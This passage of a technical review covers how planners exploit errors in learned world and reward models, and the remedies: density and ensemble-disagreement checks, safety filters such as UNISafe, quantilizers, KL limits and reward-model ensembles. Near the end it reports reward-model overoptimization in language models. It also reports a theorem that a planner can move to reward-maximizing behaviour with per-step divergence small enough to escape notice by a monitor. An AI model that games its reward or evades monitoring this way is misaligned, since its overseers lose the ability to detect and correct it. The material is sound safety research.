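Suppose the planner rejects any plan with a step whose density is below 1/8. From position 0, three steps right all pass and earn 3, while three steps left all pass and earn −3, so the agent moves right. At position 1 it plans again, but the third step of a plan to keep moving right starts from position 3, where every action has a density below 1/8. The agent can't turn back, because the log contains no leftward move from position 1. Every plan now fails the check, even though the agent's first move passed it.

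A four-step plan would have revealed the dead end in time. But Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning horizon, the density check fails on some log, and that the actions at the dead end can be arbitrarily rare. Longer horizons also require more computation and let model errors build up further.

The example shows that an agent can be forced to break a density limit, but not that breaking it does any harm. Moving along the line is just addition, so if an ensemble had learned to add, its predictions at position 3 would agree and be correct. The agent also gets less reward if it keeps to the limit, since it has to go left. A disagreement check would have the same weakness if the models disagreed only at the dead end.

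### Scoring the rarest step still to come

Kang and colleagues' remedy is a function called a Lyapunov density model, or LDM. It scores each state and action by the rarest step that the agent will have to take from then on. Let $E(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$, where $P$ is the density of the data, so that rarer pairs have higher values of $E$. The LDM is

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t \ge 0}\; E(s_t,a_t)$$

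The maximum finds the rarest step on each path, and the minimum finds the path whose rarest step is the least rare. On the number line, after a step right, the agent does best to walk to position 3 and stay there, so $G$ is $\ln 8{,}000$, or 8.99. After a step left, it can walk to −3 and stay, so $G$ is $\ln 8$, or 2.08. A planner that limits $G$ to 2.08 rejects the first step right, even if it plans only one step ahead.

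No program can list every infinite path, so Kang and colleagues compute $G$ by repeating an update:

$$G(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \max\Big\{E(s,a),\; \min_{a'} \gamma\, G(s',a')\Big\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. The update resembles the Bellman update of reinforcement learning, which adds the current reward to the best future value, but it instead takes the larger of the current step's rarity and the lowest value of $G$ available at the next step. If $G$ starts equal to $E$ and $\gamma$ is 1, the score for stepping right from position 2 rises to 8.99 in the first round of updates. The same happens at position 1 in the second round and at position 0 in the third.

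The guarantee holds because $G$ is never lower than $E$ and, after any step, some next action has a $G$ no higher than the current one. An agent that starts with $G \le -\log c$ can therefore keep $G$ within that limit forever, which keeps the density of its steps at or above $c$. Control theorists call a set that an agent can always stay inside "control-invariant". Lyapunov functions, which gave the method its name, provide such sets around a resting point. The LDM in the formula gives the largest such set for each density level, so it excludes no more than necessary.

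That set can still be tiny. Kang and colleagues computed LDMs for a system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. When the data came from random pushes averaging zero, the most common actions were weak, and an agent restricted to them could avoid drifting away only if it was very close to the centre. The agent could stay within most of the dense region when the data came from a controller that stabilised the system.

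The guarantee covers only how familiar the states are. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong about familiar states, and their proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

### How estimation error weakens the guarantee

In practice, a normalizing flow estimates the density, one network learns $G$ from recorded transitions, and another learns which action has the lowest $G$. The last step is again subject to the optimizer's curse, because an unrecorded action can be chosen if its estimated $G$ is too low. Kang and colleagues add a term to the training objective that discourages such underestimates.

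They also bound the damage from the remaining errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error in fitting each update and $\epsilon_p$ the largest error in the estimated log density. Let $R$ be the largest factor by which density can grow along any path. If the learned $G$ of the first step is at most $-\log c$, then after enough updates the agent has a sequence of actions for which

$$\log P(s_t,a_t) \;\ge\; \gamma^{-t}\left(\log c - \frac{R\,\epsilon\, e^{\epsilon_p}}{c\,(1-\gamma)}\right) - \epsilon_p$$

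Suppose $c$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. With no errors, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 1 in 290,000, because discounting gives less weight to rare steps that come later. If $R$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the term in brackets drops from −4.6 to −104.6, and the guarantee is useless from the first step.

Kang and colleagues have a better bound for systems that settle within a fixed number of steps, which need no discount. With 20 steps and the same errors, it still subtracts 20 from the log density. The equivalent bound for an ordinary density check guarantees no minimum density beyond the planning horizon, so the LDM's bound is better in principle, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps a real planner.

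### Hopper, lunar lander and blood glucose

Kang and colleagues compared four planners on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper had to reach a chosen position, a lunar lander had to touch down on a chosen pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 8.5 million transitions. One planner had no constraint. The other three each constrained one quantity, which was the LDM value, the estimated density or the variance across five dynamics models' predictions. If no sampled action met the constraint, the planner used a backup policy trained to satisfy it as well as possible.

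The three signals have different scales, so the team expressed each threshold as the percentage of recorded data that would fail it. They used the rate of failures, such as falls or dangerous glucose levels, as a stand-in for how often the agent left the data. With a low threshold on the LDM, the hopper often fell, much as it did without a constraint. With a medium threshold, it hopped to the goal. With the highest, it stood still, which kept it safe but earned little reward.

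Over five random seeds per task, the planner without a constraint rarely succeeded. Limits on density or ensemble variance improved the median reward, but the LDM did best on all three tasks. It led both at each method's best threshold and in total reward across all thresholds, so the result did not depend on one lucky setting.

Two choices favoured the LDM. All the planners looked only one step ahead, which made a step-by-step check as short-sighted as possible. When training the LDM for the hopper and the lunar lander, the team also assigned very low density to the points where runs ended early. This gave the LDM information about failure that the plain density estimate apparently lacked.

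The results provide little evidence about whether density or disagreement is the better signal. The LDM differs from the density check mainly because it looks ahead, so comparing the two supports looking ahead. The LDM differs from the ensemble check in both its signal and its use of look-ahead, and the experiment didn't test an ensemble method that looks ahead. The method doesn't require density, since an engineer could replace $E$ with ensemble variance and use the same update.

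*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the idea without training a new function. It starts with a transformer already trained on recorded data to choose actions. The transformer simulates several runs, and the method compares the rarest step in each and selects the run where that step is least rare. The transformer then simulates more runs from a piece of the selected one, and a piece of the best new run becomes the prompt for the real run. With a transformer trained on cost labels, the method lowered the average cost on 12 navigation tasks from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the permitted limit, and left the reward almost unchanged.

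Cost rose on three of the 12 tasks. Han and colleagues attribute the method's success to data in which expert runs are concentrated in safe places. If the data contained many accidents, the most common path could lead to one.

### UNISafe: looking ahead with disagreement

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy combined disagreement with look-ahead in UNISafe, a safety filter they present in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. UNISafe lets a robot's usual controller act, but replaces an action if it could lead to a failure or to a situation where the model's predictions are unreliable. The usual controller can be a neural network or a person with a joystick.

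The world model turns camera images into a compact code, and an ensemble of five or ten networks learns to predict the next code from the current code and action. Seo and colleagues kept the ensemble separate from the world model because training several whole world models together was unstable and gave less reliable uncertainty estimates.

Each network predicts a Gaussian, and UNISafe measures their disagreement by the Jensen-Rényi divergence. This is the entropy difference that Depeweg and colleagues used, but with a different kind of entropy that has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. For two networks that predict the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and whose means are $\Delta$ apart, it reduces to

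$$u = \ln 2 - \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the means are 1 cm apart and both networks predict noise of 1 cm, $u$ is 0.12. If they predict noise of 0.1 cm, the same gap gives 0.69, the maximum for this pair of networks. A gap between predictions therefore gives a lower $u$ where the networks predict a lot of noise.

The team set the cut-off by applying conformal prediction to whole runs, because the steps within a run depend on each other. For each of 100 held-out runs of the simulated robot arm, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of the steps stayed below. They sorted these 100 values and used the 96th smallest as the cut-off. There is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of the steps in a new run of the same kind will fall below it.

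This probability is an average over possible sets of held-out runs. For a real robot, the team had only 30 such runs and aimed for 90%. By their formula, the probability for one particular set of 30 would typically be between 85% and 95%.

To look ahead, UNISafe gives each situation a safety margin $m$, which is negative if a trained classifier detects a failure or if disagreement exceeds the cut-off. It then learns a value

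$$V(z) = \min\Big\{m(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z$ is the code and $z'$ the code predicted after action $a$. This is Kang and colleagues' update with the signs reversed. A negative $V$ means that every available path leads to a failure or to an unreliable prediction. Control engineers call this calculation reachability analysis. UNISafe learns $V$, along with a backup policy that keeps it as high as possible, from runs of up to 20 or 30 steps imagined by the world model.

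The backup action can also lead somewhere unfamiliar, for example if the robot starts in a strange scene. An extended version of the filter then halts the robot and waits for a person. In one test, the system kept working when a block changed colour slightly, but stopped when the image looked very different from the training data.

### False predictions that look familiar

UNISafe scores the current code and the action together, because the predicted code alone can be misleading. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that must avoid a rectangular area. No car entered the area in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving in, its next image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. That image looked like thousands in the training data, so a check on the predicted state alone would have found nothing unusual.

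Larger models make the same kind of mistake. Hansen and Wang observed that their model's videos still looked plausible as they drifted away from what would really have happened. Some detectors still score the prediction. *MEND* (2026) divides each predicted scene into patches, finds the suspicious ones and moves them back towards valid codes. That should work if the mistake leaves visible damage, but a car that jumps to an ordinary spot on the road probably leaves none.

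A density estimate could avoid this problem by scoring the model's input instead of its output. Being just outside the area and steering inwards is a rare combination for the car, whatever the model predicts next. To test this, Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 1,000 runs that never entered the unsafe region, built safety filters with the same look-ahead from several signals, and compared the filters' classifications with the exact answer. The last column shows how often the car stayed safe when the learned policy drove it.

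| Signal | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the code alone | 43.8% | 99.3% | 64.0% |
| Density of code and action | 12.3% | 98.1% | 76.9% |
| Largest predicted noise | 11.9% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Variance of ensemble means | 2.8% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

Adding the action removed most of the errors that density made on the code alone. The average of the better density signal's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states came within about a point of the Jensen-Rényi divergence's, but the gap in actual driving was 20 points. This is probably because the policy steers towards states with high safety values, which include the unsafe states that the filter wrongly approves.

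Seo and colleagues attribute the density method's errors to the difficulty of estimating likelihood for codes with many dimensions. The car's code has 544 numbers, although two coordinates and a heading are enough to describe its state. A better density estimate might therefore close some of the gap. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off. When the team loosened UNISafe's cut-off by 0.3, the share of unsafe states it approved rose from 5% to 56%.

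Scoring each step's inputs works only while those inputs are accurate. Once the model has wrongly moved the imagined car to a safe place, the next code and action are familiar, so density stays high and disagreement stays low. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the type of world model that UNISafe uses. Long imagined runs drifted towards well-recorded situations, where disagreement fell even as the predictions moved further from reality.

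Taking the minimum over future steps gives some protection here. If one step exceeds the cut-off, $V$ stays negative for the steps leading up to it, even if later steps look ordinary. In a planner that adds up penalties, the rewards of the false safe state could outweigh the same warning. But if the first false step doesn't exceed the cut-off, looking ahead cannot recover the missing warning.

Feature collapse can also hide the danger by giving a safe and an unsafe state the same code. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter then has to treat the two states alike.

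### Blocks and a Jenga tower

The block tests compare the signals on a harder task. A simulated Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, some of which failed, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts. Runs that timed out count as unfinished.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
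|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe with density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| UNISafe with predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

All four versions of UNISafe failed less often than the filter that looked ahead only for known failures. The Jensen-Rényi version failed 4 percentage points less often than the density version and succeeded 6 points more often. With 1,000 starts each, those gaps are two to three standard errors, not counting any variation from retraining the filters. This is evidence that disagreement is a better signal than density, but its advantage is much smaller than in the car test. The version that used the variance of the means failed least often, mainly because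 it stopped the arm from finishing in more than a quarter of runs.

UNISafe also helped when the block's size, weight and friction varied. Failures fell from 52% to 22% with the original controller, and from 58% to 31% with one that imitated successful runs. The team also trained a controller with an ordinary penalty on disagreement, subtracted at every step, which failed in 63% of runs on the standard task. Adding the filter reduced this to 26% but left a third of runs unfinished. The filter included a classifier trained on failures as well as the look-ahead, and the team reports only one penalty weight. The test therefore doesn't show whether the look-ahead, the classifier or the choice of weight made the difference.

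Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm, where the task was to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data was 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. The team replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that accounted only for recorded failures. UNISafe overrode 19% of the commands and the other filter 8%. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty signal adds protection, but the team didn't test density on the real robot.

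The uncertainty signal helps more when the data contains few failures. In another car test, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 safe expert runs with different numbers of random runs, some of which hit an obstacle. With 10 random runs, the average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 79% without the uncertainty signal and 93% with it. With 500 random runs, it was 97% either way. Once the data contained enough collisions, the model could predict them, and the filter no longer had to treat unfamiliarity as a sign of danger.

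*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) includes UNISafe's uncertainty margin in its own filter to discourage model exploitation.

### When the world changes but still looks familiar

UNISafe assumes that nothing unexpected disturbs the robot. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a case where this is false. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it and stayed below the cut-off until the car crashed. All the networks had learned the old speed, so they agreed on the wrong position. A density signal would probably have missed the change too, since the car's images and steering commands looked normal.

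Their own filter waits for the next camera image and measures how far the prediction was from the code that the image produces. It then checks every code within a radius of the next prediction and acts on the lowest safety value among them. The radius is a quantile of past errors, and the target is for 20% of errors to exceed it. When an error exceeds the radius, the quantile's level rises by 4 percentage points, which enlarges the radius. Otherwise the level falls by 1 point and the radius shrinks. In the slippery zone, the filter detected the errors and steered the car away from the obstacle.

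The method can react only after at least one wrong prediction, so it cannot warn against a fatal first step. Its guarantee is also loose. With the settings for a simulated arm, the bound allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps of a 100-step run. The bound also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes. UNISafe's cut-off depends on the same assumption.

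UNISafe did better in Cao and Bansal's test with a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. It had the fewest failures of any method when the team changed the timing of the model's steps or delayed its images. But disagreement crossed the cut-off so often that the arm frequently stalled. The backup policy treats every unfamiliar state as a failure, so once the arm entered one, it had no good way to return to a familiar state.

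When a real robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, UNISafe detected sudden jerks as unfamiliar and prevented many of the failures they would have caused. But when the images were ten steps old, the disagreement among its models stayed low, and the best earlier filter rescued half as many failing runs as Cao and Bansal's method. An old image paired with a current command can look like an ordinary moment in the logged data, and a longer forecast from that image still starts from an outdated state.

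## Whether either signal survives a planner that searches hard

A caution signal's average accuracy doesn't show how well it protects a planner that searches hard. If a signal catches 99% of the plans that a model badly overrates and never raises a false alarm, then when 1,000 of 9,000 candidate plans are overrated, about ten of them get past it. Only about one in 800 of the plans that pass is overrated. But if the overrated plans have the highest predicted scores, a planner that takes the top score will choose one of those ten every time. With only 90 candidates, ten of them overrated, the same signal lets a bad plan through in about 10% of searches.

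Refining the candidates round by round makes this worse, because each round moves them towards plans that the signal wrongly scores as safe. Misleading dips in ensemble variance caused this problem for Suh and colleagues' gradient planner.

### When a longer search loses solved problems

Several studies from 2026 examine this in world models that plan from images. In LeWorldModel, a network turns each camera image into a code of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the code that a sequence of actions leads to. The planner searches for the sequence whose predicted final code is closest to the code of a goal image. It usually samples 300 sequences, centres a new batch on the best 30 and repeats this for 30 rounds. DINO-WM works similarly but takes its codes from a ready-made image network.

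Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the planner's current plan after every round of search. In DINO-WM's Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. At round 30, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With LeWorldModel, the share of solved problems lost was 47% on Reacher (a two-link arm), 16% on Cube (a robot arm moving a cube) and 7% on TwoRoom (walking between two rooms). Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of solved problems and six lost 8% or less, so a long search is not always harmful.

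The model stayed fixed during the search, but its predictions became less accurate for the remaining candidates. On the Wall task, an average of 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their real outcomes at round 10, compared with 44% at round 20.

A data error caused much of the trouble on this task. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but one in the stored positions, so the model predicted that an action would move the agent half as far as it really did. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the planner succeeded 82% of the time.

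One test of density measured how far the predicted final code was from the nearest training code. On problems that the search had solved at some point, this distance distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance. The planner had searched for endings that resembled the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image, so a false ending looked as familiar as a true one. A score for each code and action together might have done better, but the comparison did not include one. Limiting actions to the recorded range, a crude form of density limit, raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 52% but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom.

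On the Wall task, penalizing disagreement among five predictors raised success from 39% to 61%. However, the team tested disagreement as a penalty during the search and distance as a detector of failed plans afterwards, so the results don't show which signal works better. They did not test disagreement on LeWorldModel.

Their own remedy, the round-trip check, did better than either. A small network takes two consecutive predicted codes and estimates the total action that would connect them. The planner penalises a plan if this estimate differs from the action it proposed. Success rose to 76% on the Wall task and from 64% to 79% on Cube. The check also weakened under a longer search, and success on the Wall task fell to 65% after 60 rounds. Where the ordinary planner seldom lost problems it had already solved, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to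 52%.

### Failures of search and failures of scoring

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from bad scoring by having the model score a plan known to work. If the model scores that plan better than everything the planner tried, the search was at fault; otherwise, the scoring was.

They also bound what bad scoring can cost. Suppose the errors in the predicted costs have a typical size of $\sigma$ and are unrelated to the real costs. If the planner picks the best-scoring of $N$ fixed candidates, then on average

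$$\text{real cost of the chosen plan} - \text{lowest real cost available} \;\le\; 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

With 9,000 candidates the limit is about 8.5σ, and with 36,000 it is about 9.2σ. The planner can safely search harder if good and bad plans differ by much more than this, but it may choose mainly on error if they differ by less. The limit is only a guide for planners that adapt their candidates, because the later candidates depend on the errors.

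The experiments matched this account fairly well. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the model preferred the known solution to every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures. A search four times larger raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 of 96 on a separate set of PushT problems. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. (A second model improved from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

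When a model's scores are unreliable, staying close to the data can work better than using the model at all. For each new Metaworld task, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences that matched it best. Executing the average of the 30 solved 127 of 168 tasks (76%), while using a model to pick one of them solved 84 or 87 (50% or 52%), depending on the model. Picking one at random would have solved about 45%, so the models' picks were only slightly better than chance.

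The retrieval used the target position of the robot's hand, and without it the average solved only 13 tasks. On the Wall task, where recorded agents passed through the door at different times, averaging solved 3 of 64 problems, while starting the search from the recordings solved 59. None of these comparisons included a disagreement penalty.

### False low-cost regions in LeWorldModel

A planner can get trapped even when its dynamics model is perfect. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that LeWorldModel's success on TwoRoom fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away. In every failed run, the agent got stuck in one area. Maps of the planning cost showed regions far from the goal whose codes were misleadingly close to the goal's code.

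To check whether prediction errors caused the failures, the team replaced the learned predictor with the simulator. On 100 of the most distant goals, the planner succeeded 19% of the time with the simulator and 24% with the learned predictor. A faulty measure of progress was leading the planner to the wrong places. An ensemble of accurate dynamics models would agree about where the agent would end up, and that place could be common in the data, so neither signal would give a warning.

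Their remedy is a graph that links each code from the training data to its close neighbours. The planner measures the distance to the goal along these links instead of in a straight line. This raised success on the most distant TwoRoom goals to 95%. On equally hard settings of the other tasks, success rose from 81% to 100% on Reacher, from 35% to 51% on Cube and from 13% to 28% on PushT.

The graph also penalises predicted codes that lie far from the training data, so the gain might have come from staying near that data. You and colleagues tested this by keeping the penalty but measuring straight-line distances between the graph's points. The planner then succeeded on 41% of the distant TwoRoom goals, so staying near the data accounted for about 14 of the 67 percentage points gained there. It accounted for little or nothing in most other settings.

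*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also attributes LeWorldModel's failures on distant goals to the planning objective. Among three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best long-range planner.

Prediction errors matter more on other tasks. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 300 candidate plans by their predicted codes and again by the codes of their real outcomes. On PushT, the rank correlation with the true distance to the goal was 0.19 for predicted codes and 0.63 for real ones. On each task, only about three or four plans were in the top 30 under both scores, and chance would give three. These candidates came from the last round of a search, where the plans are already similar and hard to rank, so the overlap probably understates how useful the model is earlier in the search.

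*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) adds a second test of each plan's ending. Its planner, LEAP, decodes the predicted final code into physical quantities, such as the position of a block, and adds a penalty, called an energy, if these differ from the goal. A network trained on recorded runs proposes the starting plan, gradient steps refine it, and a final step forces every action into the allowed range. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The energy term accounted for less than half of this gain, since in a separate 50-trial test the planner reached 91.0% without it and 96.5% with it. LEAP needs the goal as numbers, which a robot with only a goal photograph would lack.

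Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, discard the parts of the code that are hard to predict from one step to the next. They fit a matrix $A$ to recorded transitions and model the next code as

$$z' = Az + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise covariance} = I - AA^\top$$

A direction in the code that keeps 99% of its value at each step has a noise variance of 0.02, while one that keeps 20% has a variance of 0.96. The planner measures distance to the goal only along the most predictable directions. With a longer planning horizon, this raised success from 60.0% to 96.7% on TwoRoom and from 42.0% to 96.7% on a simple maze, but it helped little on tasks that involve contact. The noise here is variation within the recorded transitions, not disagreement between models.

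The table summarises the four remedies on LeWorldModel. The studies used different goals, horizons and replanning rules, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Task | Standard planner | With remedy | Compared with disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip check | Cube | 64% | 79% | Only on DINO-WM |
| Neighbour graph | TwoRoom, distant goals | 27% | 95% | No |
| LEAP | Average of four tasks | 77.5% | 94.8% | No |
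| Projection | TwoRoom, long horizon | 60.0% | 96.7% | No |

*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) comes closest to building disagreement into this kind of planner. It predicts the final code both directly and through an intermediate point, and can penalise the difference between the two predictions. Because both come from a single model, the penalty would not detect an error that affects them equally.

### Quantilizers

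A behaviour prior can limit how hard a planner searches, as well as where. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent for which the designer chooses a fraction $q$ and a trusted base policy, such as the parcel arm's old controller. The agent ranks the base policy's possible plans by predicted value and keeps the top plans that together make up a share $q$ of that policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the top 1%.

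Let $\beta(a)$ be the probability that the base policy chooses plan $a$, and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. Dropping the other plans multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[c]$$

If the base policy is the old controller, which injures someone in one lift out of 10,000, and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer injures someone in at most one lift out of 100. It reaches that limit only if the model ranks every injurious plan in the top 1%.

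The dynamics model does not appear in the bound, so the guarantee holds however wrong the model's predictions are and however thoroughly the planner ranks the plans. By contrast, every guarantee for the distance and disagreement penalties depends on how the signal relates to model error.

The bound is useful only if the search is weak. At $q = 0.0001$, the bound in this example rises to one injury per lift, which guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the agent draws a complete plan once. If it redraws at every step, the factors multiply, so even a mild $q$ of 0.5 can make a bad sequence 1,024 times as likely after ten steps.

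Many systems use a looser limit, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, from its base policy. But another policy with a divergence of 4.6 could choose a dangerous act 57% of the time when the base policy chooses it once in 10,000, because the divergence limits only the average log ratio between the policies' probabilities.

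### Staying close to a learned imitator

Both limits also assume that the designer has the trusted policy itself, but usually the designer has only a network that imitates it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person or controller it learned from.

Suppose the old controller never swings the arm across a walkway, but the imitator gives such a swing a probability of 0.5%. The controller's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005, so the imitator is good by the usual measure. A planner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but still swings the arm across the walkway once in 200 times, so its divergence from the controller is infinite.

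The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that could describe the demonstrator, with shorter programs starting at higher weight. We can alter any such program by adding an instruction to maximise reward from the moment event $E$ happens. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits to write, the altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Until $E$ happens, both programs predict the same actions, so no amount of data can separate them. When $E$ happens, the imitator still gives reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least $2^{-\Delta}$.

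A planner can then switch to that behaviour with a total divergence of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it goes on acting. If $\Delta$ were 20, the imitator's share would be about one in a million. Over 10,000 later actions, the planner's divergence would average 0.002 bits per action, which would look negligible to anyone monitoring single steps.

More demonstrations hardly help. New data rules out only events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The weakness is greatest in unfamiliar situations, where an imitator that represents its uncertainty about the demonstrator's behavior accurately has to spread its probability widely.

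The theorem matters for safety only if behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is dangerous, which the paper argues is plausible for very capable agents whose reward differs from what the designers want. Because no real network is an ideal imitator, the team tested whether the argument applies in practice by fine-tuning the language model Mixtral with reinforcement learning. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the fine-tuned model exploited this, with results that the paper calls bad but not catastrophic. The experiment did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple to describe.

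Changing the measure of closeness can make things worse. A limit on total variation, the measure in Buckman and colleagues' proximal penalty, lets a planner move a fixed share of probability to any act. With a limit of 5%, the planner could, 5% of the time, choose an act the demonstrator would never choose, even if the imitator were perfect.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose bringing disagreement into the behaviour prior. Their imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If three models give a swing across the walkway probabilities of 0, 1% and 30%, the imitator gives it 0, and a KL limit then forbids it. This imitator also takes too much computation to run exactly, and nobody has yet tested the proposal.

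### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to models of the world instead of models of the demonstrator. Their agent assigns a probability to every world model in a large set. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold $b$, then picks the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. Ni and colleagues would replace this pessimistic objective with an average.

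Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. Lifting a parcel by the corner has a return of 0.9 in the first two models but 0.1 in the third, where the grip slips. Lifting it by the middle has a return of 0.6 in every model. With $b = 0.95$, the agent keeps three models and lifts by the middle. With $b = 0.8$, it keeps two and lifts by the corner. As in Rigter and colleagues' method, uncertainty that doesn't affect the return doesn't change the choice.

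Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. Its designers do not have to list the events they fear. For any unprecedented event, a rich enough set of models includes some that fit all the data but predict zero reward once the event occurs. The data cannot rule these models out, so a pessimistic agent avoids the event.

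The agent would learn little by itself, so a mentor (a person or a known safe policy) chooses the action when the agent asks. The agent asks more often when the mentor seems likely to do better. Over time, the probability of asking falls to zero and the agent comes to perform at least as well as the mentor. The mentor may still cause a new event, after which the agent is free to repeat it.

The proofs assume that the true world is in the agent's set of models, that the mentor's policy is in a similar set, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. They do not assume that states ever repeat. The main drawback is that no computer could run the agent in its general form. The guarantee would also prevent the agent from causing beneficial events that have never happened before. An ensemble of five networks is a poor substitute, because networks trained on the same records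 tend to share their errors, and none is likely to predict that an unrecorded event will end all reward.

### Reward models for language models

The most extensive experiments on hard search use language models, and they concern errors in the reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score answers. The dynamics contain no error, because the next state is the text so far plus the next word. These results therefore apply to robot planners only by analogy.

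Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained small reward models to copy a larger one that stood in for the true reward. They then optimised answers against the small models and measured the KL divergence from the initial policy. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the true reward follows a roughly quadratic curve, rising at first and then falling as optimisation continues.

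A simple way to search is to draw $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. This makes any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely, so the quantilizer's bound applies with $1/q = n$. The divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so a fairly hard search can produce only a modest divergence.

Whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation also depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose one in a million of the initial policy's answers is an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000. A new policy that gives this answer 1% of the time gains 100 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the initial policy is only 0.08. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if extreme errors are common enough, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with little divergence and be no more useful than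 the initial policy. The reward models they tested did not appear to have errors of this kind.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested disagreement in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. They scored each answer either by the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models or by the average score minus a penalty for variance. Both methods almost eliminated the late fall in true reward when the search picked the best of $n$ answers. Under reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, ensembles reduced the fall. Combining them with a small KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, worked better than either did alone and prevented the fall without lowering performance.

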